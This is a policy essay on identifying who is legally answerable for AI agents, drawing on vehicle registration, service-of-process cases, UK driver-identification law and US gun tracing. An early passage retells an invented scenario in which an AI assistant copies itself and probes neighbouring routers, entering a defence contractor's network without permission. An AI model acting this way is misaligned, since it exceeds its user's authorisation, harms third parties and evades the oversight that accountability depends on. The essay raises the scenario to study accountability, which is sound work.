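# Vehicle registration, firearm licensing and explosives permits as models for identifying who answers for an AI agent

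## What it means for someone to answer for a machine

Vehicle registration, firearm licensing and explosives permits connect dangerous objects to named people. Police and victims can start from a number plate or serial number, which an official or commercial record links to a name. Some legal scholars now propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on general instructions, using tools such as email, code or payments.

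A person harmed by an AI agent may know exactly what happened and still have nobody to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case set in 2030. A homeowner accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network without permission. One log entry shows that an agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved a route. Nobody claims that agent, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Investigators can establish that the agents got in mostly through default passwords, but not whose agents they were.

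That story is fiction, but banks already face a milder form of the problem. Some have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who says this is because the industry has no agreed standard for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised it to do, or determining who is liable when it goes wrong.

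### Who might answer

An answerable person is the human or legal entity that a victim can sue, or that a state can fine or prosecute, for what a thing or an agent did. An AI agent cannot currently fill that role. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which the law classes as objects even though they can injure people. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible, as Blycha and colleagues recount.

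The victim therefore has to find a person, and an agent usually has several behind it. The developer trains the model. The provider offers the agent as a service, the deployer puts it to work, and the user is the one on whose behalf it acts. Suppose a travel company rents a booking agent from a software firm, which built it on a model from an AI laboratory, and a customer asks it for a cheap flight to Lisbon. The laboratory is the developer, the software firm the provider, the travel company the deployer and the customer the user. If the agent goes looking for a better fare by guessing its way into an airline's staff system, the airline has four candidates. It may not know the name of any of them. (One company can also hold several of these roles at once, which makes the search easier.)

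The four parties often agree by contract which of them bears which loss. *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, gives the example of a model developer that tries to exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and make the deployer responsible instead. The airline in the Lisbon case signed none of these contracts and has probably never seen them. Developers do not seem to rely on such terms to keep them out of court. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic, which develops Claude, warned investors in November 2026 that it might face claims over its agents' autonomous acts "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

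### Identification, liability and permission

Debates about responsibility for AI agents tend to treat three separate jobs as one. A register identifies a person, a liability rule determines who must pay or face punishment, and a licence controls who may act at all.

An example from Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, helps to distinguish registration, liability and licensing. A city lists its taxi drivers, gives each one a number and requires the number to appear in the cab, so that a passenger robbed by a driver at night need only remember the number. This register supplies only the driver's name. A liability rule determines whether the cab company owes the passenger compensation as well as the driver, and a licensing rule determines whether a man with three robbery convictions may drive a taxi at all. A city could adopt any one of these measures without the other two.

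Registration means a record, required or offered by law, that ties a thing or an activity to a named person. A licence or permit is permission that someone must obtain before owning or doing something, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Friedman, an economist who argued against most occupational licensing, made the same distinction. Under registration alone, an authority cannot turn away anyone who is willing to give a name. He thought the distinction was hard to maintain, because people already in a trade push for registration to become licensing.

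Proposals for AI already blur the line between registration and licensing. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for a public register of AI agents and suggests that businesses should have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. An authority could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, which would work as an "off-switch". By Friedman's definition, registration that can be revoked in this way is partly a licence. The distinction matters for any comparison with cars or guns because a system that only records names needs far less administration than one that judges applicants.

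Identifying who is behind an AI agent is also a separate question from whether they are liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how English law is likely to treat harm that nobody caused deliberately. As Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarises it, a developer or deployer is liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on what the AI could and could not do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. This test assumes that the claimant has already found the developer or deployer. In the Air Canada dispute, the customer knew from the start which company to pursue, and the argument was about whether that company had to answer for the chatbot.

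Hadfield makes the same distinction from the legislator's point of view. A government might make the user or developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for whatever an agent does. It would still need a second law that publicly ties each agent to an accountable person, because a claimant has to know where to send the court papers. This formal delivery, called service of process, is ordinarily required for a lawsuit to proceed. Companies register a contact and an address for legal documents with the state, so a claimant does not have to hunt for their shareholders. Blycha and colleagues find no equivalent registered record of who is responsible for an agent.

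### The identification chain

Four links, together called the identification chain, connect a harm to a remedy. The thing involved must carry a mark, a person or device must capture the mark, the record for that mark must be accurate, and the law must make the person named in the record answerable.

When a car hits a cyclist after dark and drives off, registration helps the cyclist find someone to sue only if several conditions hold. The car must carry its own genuine plate, a witness or camera must catch the number, and the registry must show the current owner and an address where that owner lives. Even then, the registry names the owner, who may have been asleep at home while a nephew was driving. The law must therefore either make owners answer for people who borrow their cars or make them say who was driving. If any of these conditions fails, the cyclist has no one to sue unless the police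 find the driver some other way.

Such breaks are common. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026) estimates that American police recorded about 919,000 hit-and-run crashes in 2023, 15 percent of all recorded crashes. Information was missing for 53 percent of the drivers who fled fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023, in many cases probably because police never caught them. That figure leaves out every driver who stopped, so it doesn't measure how often number plates fail in general. But a plate matters most when the driver flees, and in those cases it often fails to identify the driver, even after a death.

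The crash data only hint at which link failed in the unsolved cases. Nearly four in five of the deaths in these crashes happened in the dark, when plates are hard to read. Among the drivers police identified, 2.8 percent were in unregistered vehicles and 1.6 percent in stolen ones, so the record was missing or misleading in only a small share of those cases. Far more often, the driver was not the owner. Only 43.5 percent of the identified drivers owned the vehicle, while 39.5 percent were driving one that belonged to another private person, perhaps often a relative or friend. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cautions that drivers who get away may differ from those who do not. For instance, an owner can turn in a borrower, which would make borrowed cars look more common than they are.

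A complete chain does not guarantee payment either. The person at the end of it may be dead, abroad or without money, as Arbel and colleagues point out about the humans behind AI agents.

### Why agents are harder to mark than objects

A registration plate works because a car is a single object that stays the same car for years. An agent has no body to attach a plate to, and even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres. Copying an agent is also quick and cheap, and the copies can divide a task between them. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents at once.

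Blycha and colleagues note that sub-agents often disappear when their task ends, while other copies persist and carry on with work of their own, sometimes without the knowledge of the person responsible for them. They point out that company law requires a corporation to register a subsidiary it sets up, but an agent can create another agent without any record. Anyone who wanted to register agents the way vehicles are registered would first have to decide whether to register the model, each running copy, or the account that pays for the computing. Registering only the model would not distinguish one customer's agent from another's.

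A victim also cannot rely on the name an agent gives. In the 2030 story, the only lead is a build number that the agent supplied, and any other agent could have supplied the same one. Agents can also present credentials, which are digital data showing which account, key or organisation they act under. Credentials can establish that an agent had technical permission to connect, but Blycha and colleagues judge that they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it.

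The problem was smaller with early agents because they could do little alone. Hadfield observes that in mid-2025 an agent such as OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries or an airline ticket until the user typed in a name and card details. That step identified a human to the seller, and developers are working to remove it.

Everyone who builds or uses an AI agent takes on some risk of liability, so even a careful user would, other things equal, prefer the agent's acts to be hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues, who call tying each AI action to a human principal "thin identity", expect that some information will be missing and that some will be deliberately concealed. They add that starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

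### Six questions for any register

Existing systems for cars, guns and explosives had to deal with most of these difficulties in some form, and they did not all deal with them in the same way. Six questions bring out the differences:

- What carries the mark? It might be the object, a part of it, or only the paperwork that travels with it.
- Whom does the record name? An owner, a buyer and an operator can be three different people, and where a company holds the permit someone has to decide which humans inside it to list.
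- How does anyone check the name? An official may compare it with an identity document or fingerprints, or may simply accept what the applicant writes down.
- Who may look it up? Hadfield would keep a register of the most advanced AI models confidential to government, but wants identification for agents to be public, since private claimants have to be able to use it.
- What follows in law from being named? Possibly nothing beyond a visit from an investigator. At the other extreme, the named person pays for whatever the thing did.
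- What happens to people who never register? A fine may persuade some of them to sign up, but it does nothing for a victim unless the police can find the offender by other means.

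## Vehicle registration and the path from plate to defendant

On 25 April 1901 New York became the first American state to require motor vehicles to carry identification. Owners had to register with the state and display their initials on the back of the vehicle, in letters at least three inches high. *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry, 2016) describes how owners supplied their own letters, fixing metal house letters to leather or wood or painting their initials on the bodywork. Because too many owners shared initials and some displayed invented ones, New York began giving each owner a number instead in May 1903.

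Massachusetts was the first state to issue plates itself, while New York still left owners to supply their own. According to the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles' *History of the Plate*, the state issued 3,241 enamelled iron plates in the last four months of 1903 and had reached plate number 26,207 by the end of 1907.

Motorists had welcomed the New York law. Until then each town made its own rules about cars, and the law stopped local authorities from banning cars. Owners gave up some anonymity in return for access to the roads, which probably made registration easier to accept.

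### Plate, identification number and title

Besides its plate, a modern car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character string that the manufacturer assigns and that stays with the car for life. A title is the state's document showing who owns the car and whether a lender has a claim on it. Registration allows the car onto public roads for a fixed period and links the plate number to the VIN and to a person.

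A bystander can use only the plate, because nobody can read a VIN off a moving car. But anyone with a screwdriver can swap a plate, while the VIN is harder to disguise because manufacturers put it on several parts of the car. Police therefore tend to start from the plate and use the VIN to check that the car they have found is the one in the record. The title matters more to buyers and lenders than to accident victims.

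Plates do not always stay with one car, so an investigator needs the date of the crash as well as the plate number. A Massachusetts seller keeps the plates and can move them to the next car, while standard California plates normally stay with the vehicle. The registration record may also name someone who leases the car rather than its owner, because the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2*, the state's rule on applications, requires the owner to apply but lets the registrar accept an application from a person leasing it.

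Vehicle law assigns one number to the vehicle and another to the right to use it. A register of AI agents could similarly give one identifier to a model and another to the account that runs it.

### One collision, step by step

Suppose a grey Honda comes out of a side street in Worcester, Massachusetts, knocks down a pedestrian, breaks her wrist and drives on. A man at a bus stop writes down the plate number.

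The police enter the number in the registry's system and get a name, an address and a description of the car. They can check the description against what the witness saw. If the number belongs to a red pickup truck, the witness misread it or the Honda was carrying someone else's plate. In this case it belongs to a grey Honda owned by a Mr Doyle, who lives two miles away. An officer can go to the address and look for a dent.

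The injured woman can also sue. Her lawyer gets Doyle's details from the registry, files a claim and has someone deliver the court papers to his house. Doyle replies that he was at work all day and that his lodger sometimes borrows the car.

Without some further rule, the woman might be unable to win a case against Doyle. American courts do not ordinarily hold an owner liable just for lending a car, though statutes in some states do. She would have to prove that the driver was acting for Doyle, for instance as his employee, and only Doyle and the driver know whether that is true.

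*Section 85A*, a Massachusetts statute from 1928, moves that burden to Doyle. In a lawsuit over a crash, proof that the car was registered in the defendant's name as owner is prima facie evidence that the defendant was legally responsible for the driver's conduct, which settles the point unless the defendant rebuts it. An owner who denies responsibility must say so in his written answer to the claim and then prove it.

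The woman must still prove that this car hit her, that Doyle was its registered owner on the day, that the driver was careless and that the carelessness broke her wrist. The presumption covers only the relationship between Doyle and whoever was driving. Doyle can defeat it by showing that a thief had the car, or that the lodger had borrowed it for an errand of his own. A jury may not believe him. If it does, she loses her claim against Doyle, but she has probably learned the lodger's name from his defence.

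It seems fair to put this burden on the owner, who knows who had the keys and can produce a police report if someone stole the car. But Section 85A applies only to claims for damages, so it does not help a prosecutor prove that Doyle was driving.

### Drivers from another state

Delivering the papers to Doyle is easy because he lives in Massachusetts. In the early twentieth century, a driver from another state could often avoid a lawsuit by going home. A state court's papers had no force outside the state, and a judgment against an absent person was invalid unless that person had received papers within the state or taken part in the case.

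New Jersey dealt with this by requiring out-of-state owners to register their cars there and to sign a document appointing its Secretary of State to accept court papers for them. A claimant could leave the papers at the Secretary's office with a two-dollar fee. The motor vehicle commissioner then wrote to the owner at the address on the registration application.

A New Yorker named Kane was driving across New Jersey to Pennsylvania when police arrested him. He held driver's licences from New York and New Jersey, but had not registered the car in New Jersey or signed the document. A local court fined him five dollars. His lawyers argued, among other things, that New Jersey required visitors, but not residents, to submit to its courts in advance.

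The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine in *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the power to enforce penalties helps secure obedience to the law. New Jersey could reasonably think that public safety depended on being able to establish a visiting owner's liability in its own courts, given "the speed of the automobile and the habits of men". In his view, the rule put visitors on an equal footing with residents, who could already be sued there.

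New Jersey's method didn't work for owners who never signed, because they had appointed nobody. Massachusetts removed the need for a signature with a 1923 amendment, under which driving on the state's roads was enough to appoint the registrar of motor vehicles to receive papers in any case arising from a crash there. Pawloski used this procedure to sue Hess, a Pennsylvanian who he said had injured him by careless driving on a Massachusetts highway, and won damages.

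Hess objected that nobody had served him in Massachusetts, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927). Building on Kane's case, the Court reasoned that if a state may keep a visitor off its roads until he signs an appointment, it may treat his driving as equivalent to signing. The Court also relied on the limits of the procedure, which covered only claims from road accidents and let judges postpone the case to give the driver time to defend it. The claimant had to send the driver a copy of the papers by registered mail and file the signed receipt with the court.

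The notice requirement turned out to be essential. A year later the Court struck down a New Jersey statute that let claimants serve a state official without obliging anyone to tell the driver. Under such a law a dishonest claimant could win by default against somebody who had never set foot in the state. (American courts no longer need the fiction that a driver has consented. Injuring someone on a state's roads is enough of a connection for a lawsuit there.)

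These cases are about how to serve a defendant, not how to identify one. Pawloski already knew whose car had hit him and where to send the letter. A legislature could use the same method for foreign companies whose AI agents do business in its territory, by treating the agent's activity as the company's acceptance of service through a local official. The official would still need a name and address to forward the papers.

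### Making the keeper name the driver

British law deals more directly with the unidentified driver. Under section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, police who allege that a driver has committed one of a wide range of traffic offences may require the vehicle's keeper to identify the driver. Anyone else the police ask must give any information they have that might help. A person who receives a written notice ordinarily has 28 days to reply, and failing to answer is itself an offence.

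A keeper has a defence if he can show that he did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that it was reasonable not to keep one. If the company's failure to answer results from a director's consent, connivance or neglect, the director is guilty too.

The rule for companies seems the part of vehicle law most worth copying for AI agents. A delivery firm with forty vans cannot safely keep no log and then say it doesn't know who was driving when one of them jumped a red light. A business running hundreds of agents would face much the same pressure to keep records if the law required it to say which employee or customer had set a particular agent to work.

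According to *Failure to Provide Driver Information*, a guide by the English law firm Hodgkinsons, police who do not stop the driver at the time must send the registered keeper a notice within 14 days. A keeper convicted of failing to identify the driver gets six penalty points, half the total at which a driver normally loses their licence. The keeper owes this duty to the police, so an injured cyclist cannot send a section 172 notice and has to rely on the police to pursue the driver.

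A keeper who was driving must either admit it and supply evidence against himself, or say nothing and commit a different offence. Two motorists complained about this to the European Court of Human Rights. A speed camera on the M11 motorway had caught Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 miles per hour under a temporary limit of 40. He admitted driving, then tried unsuccessfully to keep the admission out of his trial. The magistrates fined him £100, with £150 in costs and six penalty points. A camera had caught Idris Francis's car at 47 in a 30 zone. He refused to say who was driving, and the court fined him £750, with £250 in costs and three points. Francis said he would have paid much less for speeding.

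In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a fair trial, by 15 votes to two. It accepted that the state had directly compelled both men to speak, but did not regard the right to silence as absolute. The court reasoned that the state regulates cars because they can cause grave injury, and that people who choose to keep and drive them know they are subject to those rules. The police could ask only about the driver's identity. A keeper who truly did not know had a defence, and the prosecution still had to prove the speeding itself. One dissenting judge objected to considering the public interest when deciding whether the right to silence should apply.

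The judgment gives limited support to a similar duty for people who run dangerous software, because much of the court's reasoning depends on how little the police could ask. A law that made a suspect hand over an agent's complete logs would require far more than a name, so the judgment would not easily support it.

### Outlawing the unregistered car

All of this assumes that the car is registered. Massachusetts courts once imposed an unusual penalty on owners who did not register. In September 1905, a Connecticut motorist, Ezra Dudley, was driving in Massachusetts when his car collided with an electric streetcar. Massachusetts let visitors who had complied with their home state's motor laws drive for up to fifteen days without registering, and Dudley had complied with Connecticut's. He had arrived on the 13th, and the collision happened on the 29th. He had made day trips to Connecticut and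 Vermont, and the car had spent a day and a half in a repair garage, but the court counted those days too and found that he had overstayed by at least a day.

In *Ezra I. Dudley vs. Northampton Street Railway Company* (1909), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Dudley was a trespasser on the public highway because his car was unregistered. The streetcar company therefore did not owe him ordinary care, only a duty not to injure him wantonly or recklessly, and he recovered nothing. The court wrote that unregistered cars were to be "no more travellers than is a runaway horse". A majority of the judges believed that the legislature had meant to protect other travellers from machines whose owners "furnished no means by which they could be identified" and made to pay.

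That reasoning fits Dudley's case poorly, because he was the injured party and had complied with a neighbouring state's registration law. Later cases extended the rule. In *Dean v. Boston Elevated Railway* the court applied it to everyone in an unregistered car, including passengers. The court even treated a car as a trespasser because a married woman had registered it in her maiden name.

In *Comeau v. Harrington* (1955), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court acknowledged that critics had widely attacked the rule and that it "could hardly find favor with us today". Some judges wanted to overrule it, but the majority left that to the legislature, which had let the rule stand for 46 years. The owner and driver of an unregistered car therefore again lost their claims against a negligent motorist.

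The legislature abolished the rule in 1959, but not retroactively. In *Ostertag v. Cahalin* (1962), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called the rule unsound but still applied it to the Ostertags, a couple who had been in a collision in November 1958 in a car illegally registered in the wife's name.

The rule was flawed because it denied injured people compensation, which benefited whichever careless driver or streetcar company had hit them. The size of the penalty had nothing to do with how hard the unregistered car was to trace. People lost the same right whether they had a bruise or a broken back, and a paperwork mistake could be punished as heavily as deliberate concealment.

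The Massachusetts Legislature's current *Section 9* is milder. Driving an unregistered car is evidence of negligence, but it does not bar the driver's own claim unless the violation was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Mistakes in the vehicle's identifying number or the applicant's address no longer make the registration invalid. The fine is at most $100 for a first offence and $1,000 for later ones. This penalty is more sensible, but a small fine is unlikely to deter a driver who intends to leave the scene.

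### How often the system fails

The system fails most visibly when drivers leave the scene. The roughly 919,000 American hit-and-run crashes in 2023 caused more than 240,000 injuries and 2,872 deaths, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, so most damaged only property. Deaths had reached a record 2,972 in 2022, as FOX 5 DC reports in *Fatal hit-and-run crashes on the rise, new AAA research shows*. They fell slightly in 2023 but made up a larger share of all traffic deaths. That year, hit-and-runs accounted for about one in four injuries to pedestrians, one in five to cyclists and one in ten to people inside vehicles.

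As already mentioned, about half of the drivers who flee fatal crashes are unaccounted for in the crash records. This is the closest available figure to a clearance rate, the share of cases that police solve. Police probably solve a smaller share of the crashes that only dent a parked car, since they have less reason to search for paint fragments or camera footage.

Licensing did not keep many of these people off the road either. Two in five of the fleeing drivers whom police identified in fatal crashes lacked a valid licence, according to the foundation. An unlicensed driver also has more to lose by stopping. But AAA, the motoring organisation behind the foundation, points to research suggesting that drivers are less likely to flee when they expect to be caught. If that is right, plates deter some drivers from fleeing even when nobody looks the plates up, much as Brandeis supposed in 1916.

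Apart from cases where the driver flees, a plate can fail to lead to a defendant because of a problem with the plate itself, the way the state issued it, or an out-of-date registration record.

Even an accurate registration record can't be found without the plate number, and some plates are unreadable. In 1923 Massachusetts began requiring a rear lamp that made the plate visible from 60 feet. In 1963 the state used substandard paint, and most of that year's plates weathered to a blank white, according to the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles. Some drivers now hide their plates on purpose, with tinted covers or devices that flip the plate out of sight as they approach a toll camera.

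Temporary tags fail at a different point, when they are issued. American states let dealers issue them so that buyers can drive before their permanent plates arrive. In Texas, dealers could print paper tags through a state computer system. Criminals obtained dealer licences or dealers' log-ins and sold tags for cars they had never stocked, often under false names. A police officer who checked such a tag could find an entry in the state's database that led to no real person. Texas abolished most paper tags in July 2025, and dealers now issue metal plates instead.

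A thief can copy the plate number of another car of the same make and colour. The thief's car then passes the check on the vehicle's description, and the letter goes to an innocent owner. Frauds like these are hard to count because a good fake looks genuine until somebody has a reason to examine it closely.

Ownership records also become outdated for more ordinary reasons, such as private sales. The state learns of a private sale only if the buyer or seller sends in the form. An early Massachusetts statute ended the registration on sale and required the seller to report the buyer's name and address. It makes sense to put this duty on the seller, because the police will otherwise come to him about the buyer's crashes, while a buyer who plans to drive uninsured would prefer to leave the record unchanged. A register of AI agents would face the same conflicting incentives whenever a customer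 took over an account or a company sold its software business.

### Who may look up a plate

Anyone can read a license plate, but the United States restricts access to the name of the vehicle's registered owner. In 1989 an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles, after a private detective had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which prohibits state motor vehicle departments from disclosing names, addresses and other personal information except for specified uses.

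Police and courts may use the records for their official work, and insurers may use them to investigate claims. A lawyer may obtain them to serve court papers or to investigate before filing a lawsuit, so the woman with the broken wrist can learn Doyle's address. Disliking where Doyle parks would not entitle a neighbour to the address. People can sue anyone who knowingly obtains or uses their details for a forbidden purpose, and the court may award them at least $2,500.

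In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the exception permitting use for litigation did not cover recruiting clients. Lawyers had obtained the details of thousands of South Carolina car buyers and written to them seeking clients for a lawsuit against dealers.

This arrangement falls between the confidential and the public register that Hadfield proposes for AI. Everyone can see the mark, and anyone with a recognised reason can obtain the name. A person harmed by an agent would need little more than that. The main drawback is that someone has to check the reasons, and a person who lies about theirs may still obtain the name.

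Plate readers raise a different objection because they photograph every passing plate and store the number with the time and place. Police value these cameras because they can find a fleeing car within minutes, but a long enough series of sightings also shows where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. The 1994 Act does little about this because it governs what the registries disclose, not what police or private companies photograph in the street.

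In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court considered a drug investigation in which police had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspect's crossings. The court held that using so few cameras, in fixed places, was not a search under the constitution because it did not reveal enough of his life. It added that tracking someone with enough cameras in enough places would be a search.

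## Firearm licences, serial numbers and gun tracing

Most American gun owners do not register their guns with anyone, unlike drivers, who register their cars with a state. The Gun Control Act of 1968 instead requires manufacturers, importers and dealers to hold a federal licence and record where each gun came from and where it went. Manufacturers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun. Someone who buys a rifle to hunt deer needs no federal licence. Congress stated in *Public Law 90-618* (1968) that it did not want the Act to deter law-abiding people from having guns for lawful purposes.

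The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces the Act. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, 127,739 businesses and collectors held licences that year, and the agency carried out 8,472 compliance inspections. At that rate, ATF would inspect the average licensee about once every fifteen years. More than half of the inspections turned up no violations. The most common violation was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns coming in and going out, which inspectors cited 40,763 times.

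### One trace, step by step

If police find a pistol after a shooting, they can send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only gun tracing centre in the United States. The center may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency with a genuine criminal investigation, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), so a victim cannot request a trace.

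The centre has no national list of guns to search, so its staff ask the manufacturer, whose records show that it shipped the pistol to a wholesaler in Kentucky. The wholesaler's records lead to a shop in Dayton. The shop's owner finds the pistol in the book of acquisitions and sales, then pulls out the matching Form 4473, which the buyer filled in and signed at the counter. According to Everytown (2026), a gun-control group, both records describe the gun. The form also gives the buyer's name, address and identity document. The detective in Toledo now knows that a Ms Pruitt bought the pistol four years ago.

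If the Dayton shop has closed for good, ATF already has its records, because a dealer who goes out of business must hand them over within 30 days. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule, puts this collection at about 1.3 billion images. Staff cannot search the images by a person's name or by text recognition, so they need to know which shop sold the gun and then look through that shop's pages.

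Congress deliberately made gun tracing cumbersome. Section 926(a) of the federal criminal code, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), forbids ATF from using new regulations to move dealers' records into a government facility or to create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions". Congress added that ban in 1986. A separate budget restriction, permanent since 2012, bars ATF from spending money to centralise licensees' records.

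### What a successful trace finds

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025. About 75 percent of traces produce a lead that police can use, according to a fact sheet from ATF (2026). The proposed rule gives a similar rate for fiscal year 2024, when the centre ran 614,995 traces and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them. Ten years earlier, it identified a buyer in about 60 percent of traces.

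Police are also recovering guns sooner after their last known sale. Among guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021, the median time from sale to recovery was 1,293 days, or about three and a half years. The share recovered less than a year after sale rose from 19.3 percent in 2017 to 32.3 percent in 2021. Americans bought unusually large numbers of guns in 2020 and 2021, which may explain part of the change, but a short interval can also mean that the buyer was working for a trafficker.

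These success rates measure how often ATF finds the recorded buyer, who is usually not the person who fired the gun. Ms Pruitt may say that she sold the pistol to a man at work for $300 in cash, or that a thief took it from her car. Federal law does not require a private seller to keep a record, run a background check or even ask the buyer's name, though some states do. If Ms Pruitt can't remember the man's surname, the trace ends with her.

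A trace can work quickly when the gun's first buyer is the offender. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, a trace of a rifle found at the scene led to Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not previously suspected. Police arrested him within hours. ATF chose this case for a fact sheet to show that its tracing centre works, so it is hardly typical. In the same fact sheet, ATF says traces help to solve thousands of crimes a year but gives no figures for arrests or convictions.

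### Straw purchases

In a straw purchase, someone who can pass a background check buys a gun for a person who cannot, or who does not want to be recorded. The buyer's name, address and identity document on the form may all be genuine, but the record is still misleading about whose gun it is.

Form 4473 asks whether the signer is the actual buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a former police officer's conviction for falsely answering yes when he bought a Glock for his uncle, even though the uncle could lawfully have bought it himself. The majority thought the law's checks and records would achieve little if they applied only to a go-between. A 2022 statute made straw purchasing a separate federal offence, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in most cases.

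Investigators seldom identify a straw buyer from a single trace, but a group of traces may reveal one. In Atlanta in 2023, a dealer reported young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. Through tracing, investigators found other shops with similar sales and more straw buyers. They traced about 116 guns and charged nine people. According to ATF, the group smuggled guns to Mexican cartels, and its alleged organiser was directing it from a Georgia state prison.

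An AI provider that checked its customers' passports would have the same weakness, because a customer could open an account for someone else. The Atlanta case suggests that unusual patterns of use would reveal more than a passport check.

### Guns without serial numbers

Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without putting a serial number on it. Companies took advantage of this by selling kits of nearly finished parts, without background checks or records. Police sent ATF about 1,600 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Nearly all of those traces failed, since without a number ATF has no manufacturer to ring. (An open-weight AI model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to run, similarly has no provider with a customer record.)

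In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated some kits as firearms, requiring sellers to have licences, kits to carry serial numbers and buyers to go through the usual background check. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person with ordinary tools could make into a working pistol in about twenty minutes. The Court held that the 1968 Act covers at least some such kits, but it did not consider whether the rule infringes the constitutional right to bear arms. A federal judge in Texas ruled in August 2026 that it does (Law360, *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*).

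Even if the rule survives, it applies only to people who sell kits and parts. Someone who prints a frame at home from a downloaded file buys nothing that a dealer would record.

### The National Firearms Act register

The federal government does keep a register for a small class of weapons. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and some disguised weapons. The register lists each weapon with the name and address of the person entitled to have it.

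A buyer must send fingerprints, a photograph and a description of the weapon to ATF, notify the local police chief, and wait for approval before taking it home. The same rules apply to private sales and shop sales. The register should therefore name the current holder, whereas a trace of an ordinary gun usually ends with the first buyer. Anyone who has a covered weapon that is not registered to them can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

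Congress built this system on its power to tax. Each transfer carried a $200 tax, which was prohibitive in 1934, and the registration rules existed to help collect it. In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero, effective January 2026, for silencers, short-barrelled guns and the miscellaneous weapons, but left the registration rules in place.

Gun owners, manufacturers and 15 states sued on the day the President signed the change. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for them in August 2026, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. The judge reasoned that a tax that raises no money could not justify the paperwork, and that Congress had never claimed to be using another power, such as its authority over interstate commerce. He limited the order to the plaintiffs, their members and their customers.

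The Justice Department did not appeal. On 9 October it announced that it would stop enforcing registration of these weapons for everyone except buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). Machine guns and destructive devices must still be registered, and buyers of the other weapons must still fill in Form 4473 and pass a background check. Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, objects that ATF applied a ruling for particular plaintiffs to the whole country. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, called this the fairest course and said it avoided a confusing patchwork of rules.

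ATF received 1.4 million applications to register or transfer these weapons in fiscal year 2025, so the change affects a large register. Many silencers sold from now on will be traceable only through dealers' books. The register lost much of its legal basis when Congress changed a tax rate, which is a warning to anyone drafting a register for something else.

### Registration and self-incrimination

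The same Act had an earlier problem in court. Before 1968, people who had obtained a covered weapon lawfully were already in the government's records and did not have to register it again. So the separate duty to register fell mostly on people who had obtained one illegally, and registering meant telling the authorities about their own crime.

The government prosecuted Haynes for possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence to this charge for people who claimed it and whom registration would have incriminated. The Court left the register in place, but the government could no longer punish these people for having unregistered guns, and they were the people the police most wanted to find.

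Congress rewrote the Act later that year. ATF's *§ 479.101 Registration of firearms* now requires the person transferring a weapon to register it to the new holder. Somebody who already has an illegal grenade cannot register it, so they have no duty to confess to it. Congress also barred prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of an offence committed before or at the time of filing, and gave existing owners a one-month amnesty.

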